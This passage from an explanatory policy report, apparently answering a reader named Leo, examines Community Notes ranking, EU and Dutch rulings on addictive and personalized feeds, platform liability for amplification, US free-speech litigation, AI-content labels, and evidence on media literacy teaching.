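In the invented example below, 90 left-leaning people and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes. A "helpful" vote counts as 1 and a vote against as 0. The baseline is 0.2, everyone is equally lenient, and the two groups' viewpoints are −1 and +1. The example omits the penalties to keep the arithmetic simple.

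| Note | Left approval | Right approval | Overall approval | Slant | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 100% | 0% | 90% | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Bridging | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.6 |

For the partisan note, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for left-leaning raters and 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for right-leaning raters, which matches their votes. A simple average would rank this note above the other one, but X would display only the other one, because the left's nine-to-one majority does not raise the partisan note's helpfulness score.

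Outsiders can check the results because X publishes both the code and the data, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) notes. The method still simplifies people's views. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X places everyone on a single line "to avoid overfitting", which means mistaking quirks in the data for real patterns. Two people who agree about taxes may disagree about a war, and a single line can't represent both facts.

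Notes also slow the spread of the posts they correct. In a 2025 study in the journal *PNAS*, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated that reposts fell by about 46% and likes by about 44% once a note appeared. The reduction over a post's whole life was much smaller, because voting takes time and many posts do most of their spreading before the note appears.

Community Notes therefore helps more with Leo's worry about false content than with his worry about outrage, because a true post that makes people furious needs no correction.

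### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to elections, public debate and users' well-being, and to take reasonable steps against them. If the European Commission suspects a breach, it can publish preliminary findings, and the company may then examine the evidence and reply. A final decision against the company can bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission described this procedure on 3 December 2026 in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, which concerned scam advertisements.

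The Commission issued at least three sets of preliminary findings about feeds in 2026. In the first, in February, it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It also found TikTok's time limits too easy to dismiss, and its parental controls ineffective because they take time and skill to set up, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

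In July the Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram. In November it returned to TikTok over "rabbit holes". *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feed that shows more and more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Researchers who looked for rabbit holes on YouTube were instead asking whether recommendations grew more extreme.

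All three cases concern compulsive use or health rather than polarization. The DSA would allow a case about public debate, but the measured effects on polarization are so small that the Commission would struggle to show how much a particular ranking had contributed.

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling users by their past behavior, such as a chronological feed. Facebook and Instagram had such an option, but it was hard to find, and the apps switched back to the personalized feed whenever someone reopened them. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025. An Amsterdam court ruled the next month that Meta must make the option easy to find and remember the user's choice.

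Meta told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri reports that Meta made them in about three, although some 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. On 10 March 2026 an appeals court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta then took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, where a win could let it restore the old design. In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), Bits of Freedom wrote that it had used Meta's platforms more than ever in the previous few months to check whether the company was obeying the order.

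The ruling gives Dutch users more control, but it probably won't make them less polarized. If they behave like users elsewhere, most will never change the setting, and switching may do little to reduce polarization among those who do, judging by the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds.

### Making companies answer for what they amplify

European courts have also begun to treat ranking as a reason to hold a company liable. Websites that host other people's posts are normally not liable for them, but in 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that a service can lose this protection if it uses an algorithm to control how content spreads, as Hof (2026) explains in *The Algorithm, Singular*.

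A court in Frankfurt applied the ruling on 16 September, in a case about scam content impersonating a financial education company on Meta's platforms. The court decided that Meta's advertising auctions and feed algorithms gave it control over distribution, and found Meta liable for damages. The judges distinguished Meta from services that let users choose which posts they see. Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, notes that the judges named "purely chronological user feeds" as a probable example of such services and wrongly included Bluesky, which has had a personalized feed since 2023.

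This approach gives companies a financial reason to take responsibility for their algorithms, which Leo would presumably welcome, but it could also push them toward the wrong remedy. A bridging-based ranking also controls distribution, so a company that adopted one might be no safer in court than Meta was. Chronological feeds are legally safer, but experiments give more support to rankings that reduce hostile posts. Hof suggests that letting users choose among several algorithms might also preserve the protection, though the Frankfurt court did not decide that.

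### An off switch, or off by default?

The Commission proposed two further laws in the fall of 2026, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is in force. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it took effect, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. As of November, the European Parliament and the member states had not taken positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

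The proposal extends consumer law, which has mostly dealt with purchases, to the time people spend. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), it treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A company could therefore break the law by manipulating people into scrolling for another hour, even if they bought nothing. Article 17 covers autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI, so it could apply to the artificial "friend" in Leo's message.

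Article 17 would mostly require companies to let users turn addictive features off. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly out of concern for business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves against designs that companies test and profit from. She compares it to cookie consent banners, which annoyed people so much that companies could use the annoyance as an argument against privacy law. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to have such features off unless a user chose them, though people who answer consultations aren't a representative sample of the public.

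Defaults matter because few people change their settings. With features on by default, the law would mainly help people who already know they have a problem. People who enjoy autoplay could restore it in a few seconds if it were off by default. The Commission's choice also shows that the worry about competition remains when legislators, rather than executives, make the decisions.

### Is a feed a form of speech?

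In the United States, the main legal objection to regulating feeds is that it threatens free speech, since the government can't overrule newspaper editors' choices about what goes on the front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated platforms' content moderation decisions as protected expression. Meta, TikTok and YouTube relied on that case to challenge SB 976, a California law that bars platforms from giving minors personalized "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent.

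On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to suspend the contested provisions of California's addictive-feeds law while the case continued. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), he reasoned that a platform expresses a moral judgment when it bars posts about self-harm, but expresses no opinion about cats when it shows someone cat videos, because it is only predicting what that person will watch. Davila called such a feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

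This is a good defense of laws that restrict engagement-based ranking, but it would not protect every law Leo's readers might want. A ranking that favors compassion or rewards posts both parties value expresses a judgment about what is good. By Davila's logic, a company that chose such a ranking would have a stronger free-speech claim than one that ranked by engagement, and a law that imposed it would be harder to defend. Legislators could more safely require companies to offer users a choice of rankings. The "mirror" is also a questionable description of X, whose algorithm amplified posts that tended to conflict with users' values.

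American juries have also ruled against platforms. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman by designing their services to be addictive, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico. In June a judge refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta had argued that it was protected by Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post, because the woman was addicted to other people's content, not to its platform.

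Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) makes the related argument that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabeled editorial decisions about other people's posts as "product design defects", which guts Section 230 without repealing it. This argument is weaker for a feature like autoplay, which works the same way whatever the next video contains, so a court can judge it without judging speech. Leo's first claim is about which posts an algorithm favors, and a law restricting that choice would be much harder to separate from the posts' content.

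### What labels do to trust

Leo asks news organizations to distinguish content that AI has generated or manipulated from content made by people. Such labels tend to make readers trust the content less, even when it is accurate. In a 2024 study with 4,976 people in the US and UK, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that labeling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate and less worth sharing. This happened whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labeling a headline "false" had about three times as large an effect.

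People reacted this way because they assumed AI had written the whole article without supervision. A single label for any use of AI would therefore mislead them about an article whose reporter used AI only to tidy the prose. The EU's AI Act is narrower than Leo's request, since its labeling rule for text on matters of public interest exempts text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

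Labels also put honest publishers at a disadvantage, because an outlet that admits to using AI loses some trust that it could have kept by hiding the fact, unless someone found out. In an experiment by Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon, American readers found news less trustworthy when it was labeled as AI-generated, but listing an article's sources largely removed this effect. Leo asks for labels and "transparency of sources" in the same paragraph, and the two seem to work better together.

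### Does literacy teaching work?

Education is the pillar with the most direct experimental support, at least for helping people judge whether news is true. In a 2020 study, Guess, Lerner and colleagues tested a short list of tips for spotting false news. The tips improved Americans' ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5%, and some of the benefit remained several weeks later. They also improved this ability by 17.5% in a highly educated group in India, but that effect didn't last. They didn't help people in a mostly rural part of northern India.

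Longer courses can succeed where tips fail. In the Indian state of Bihar, Priyadarshi Amar and colleagues randomly assigned more than 13,500 teenagers to classes on misinformation or on another subject. The misinformation classes improved students' ability to tell true stories from false ones by roughly 0.3 standard deviations (SD), and the gain lasted at least four months after the course. A 2024 meta-analysis of 49 experiments by Guanxiong Huang and colleagues found an average improvement of 0.60 SD in resilience to misinformation. The effect on belief in false stories was smaller (0.27 SD), and many of the experiments measured results soon after the lesson.

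Teaching people to doubt false news can also make them doubt true news. Emma Hoes and colleagues tested several common approaches, including literacy tips, with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The approaches reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. Since most news people see is true, a lesson that lowers trust in all news could leave them worse informed. Leo wants people to identify "trustworthy" sources, which suggests teaching them when to believe something as well as when to doubt it.

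These trials have little to do with Leo's complaint about outrage, because a person can learn to recognize fake headlines and still enjoy true stories that make the other party look awful. As for reliance on AI, a short warning gave some protection against a persuasive chatbot, but students with more AI experience didn't use AI more thoughtfully. Schools would probably do more good by having students practice helpful habits, such as asking for explanations instead of answers, than by describing how LLMs work.

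Domínguez de Olazábal's complaint about off switches applies to literacy too, because a company can keep a harmful design and blame users for not having learned to resist it. The Commission's criticism of TikTok's parental controls supports her point, since the parents with the least time and skill are the least likely to set them up. Leo partly answers this by putting responsibility before education and by making demands of companies and legislators as well as users. He also wants people to learn "what the economic principles and models of the AI economy are", which could help them press for better rules rather than cope with bad designs. Bits of Freedom used that kind of knowledge to win its case, and every Dutch user of Facebook and Instagram got the new setting whether or not they understood algorithms.
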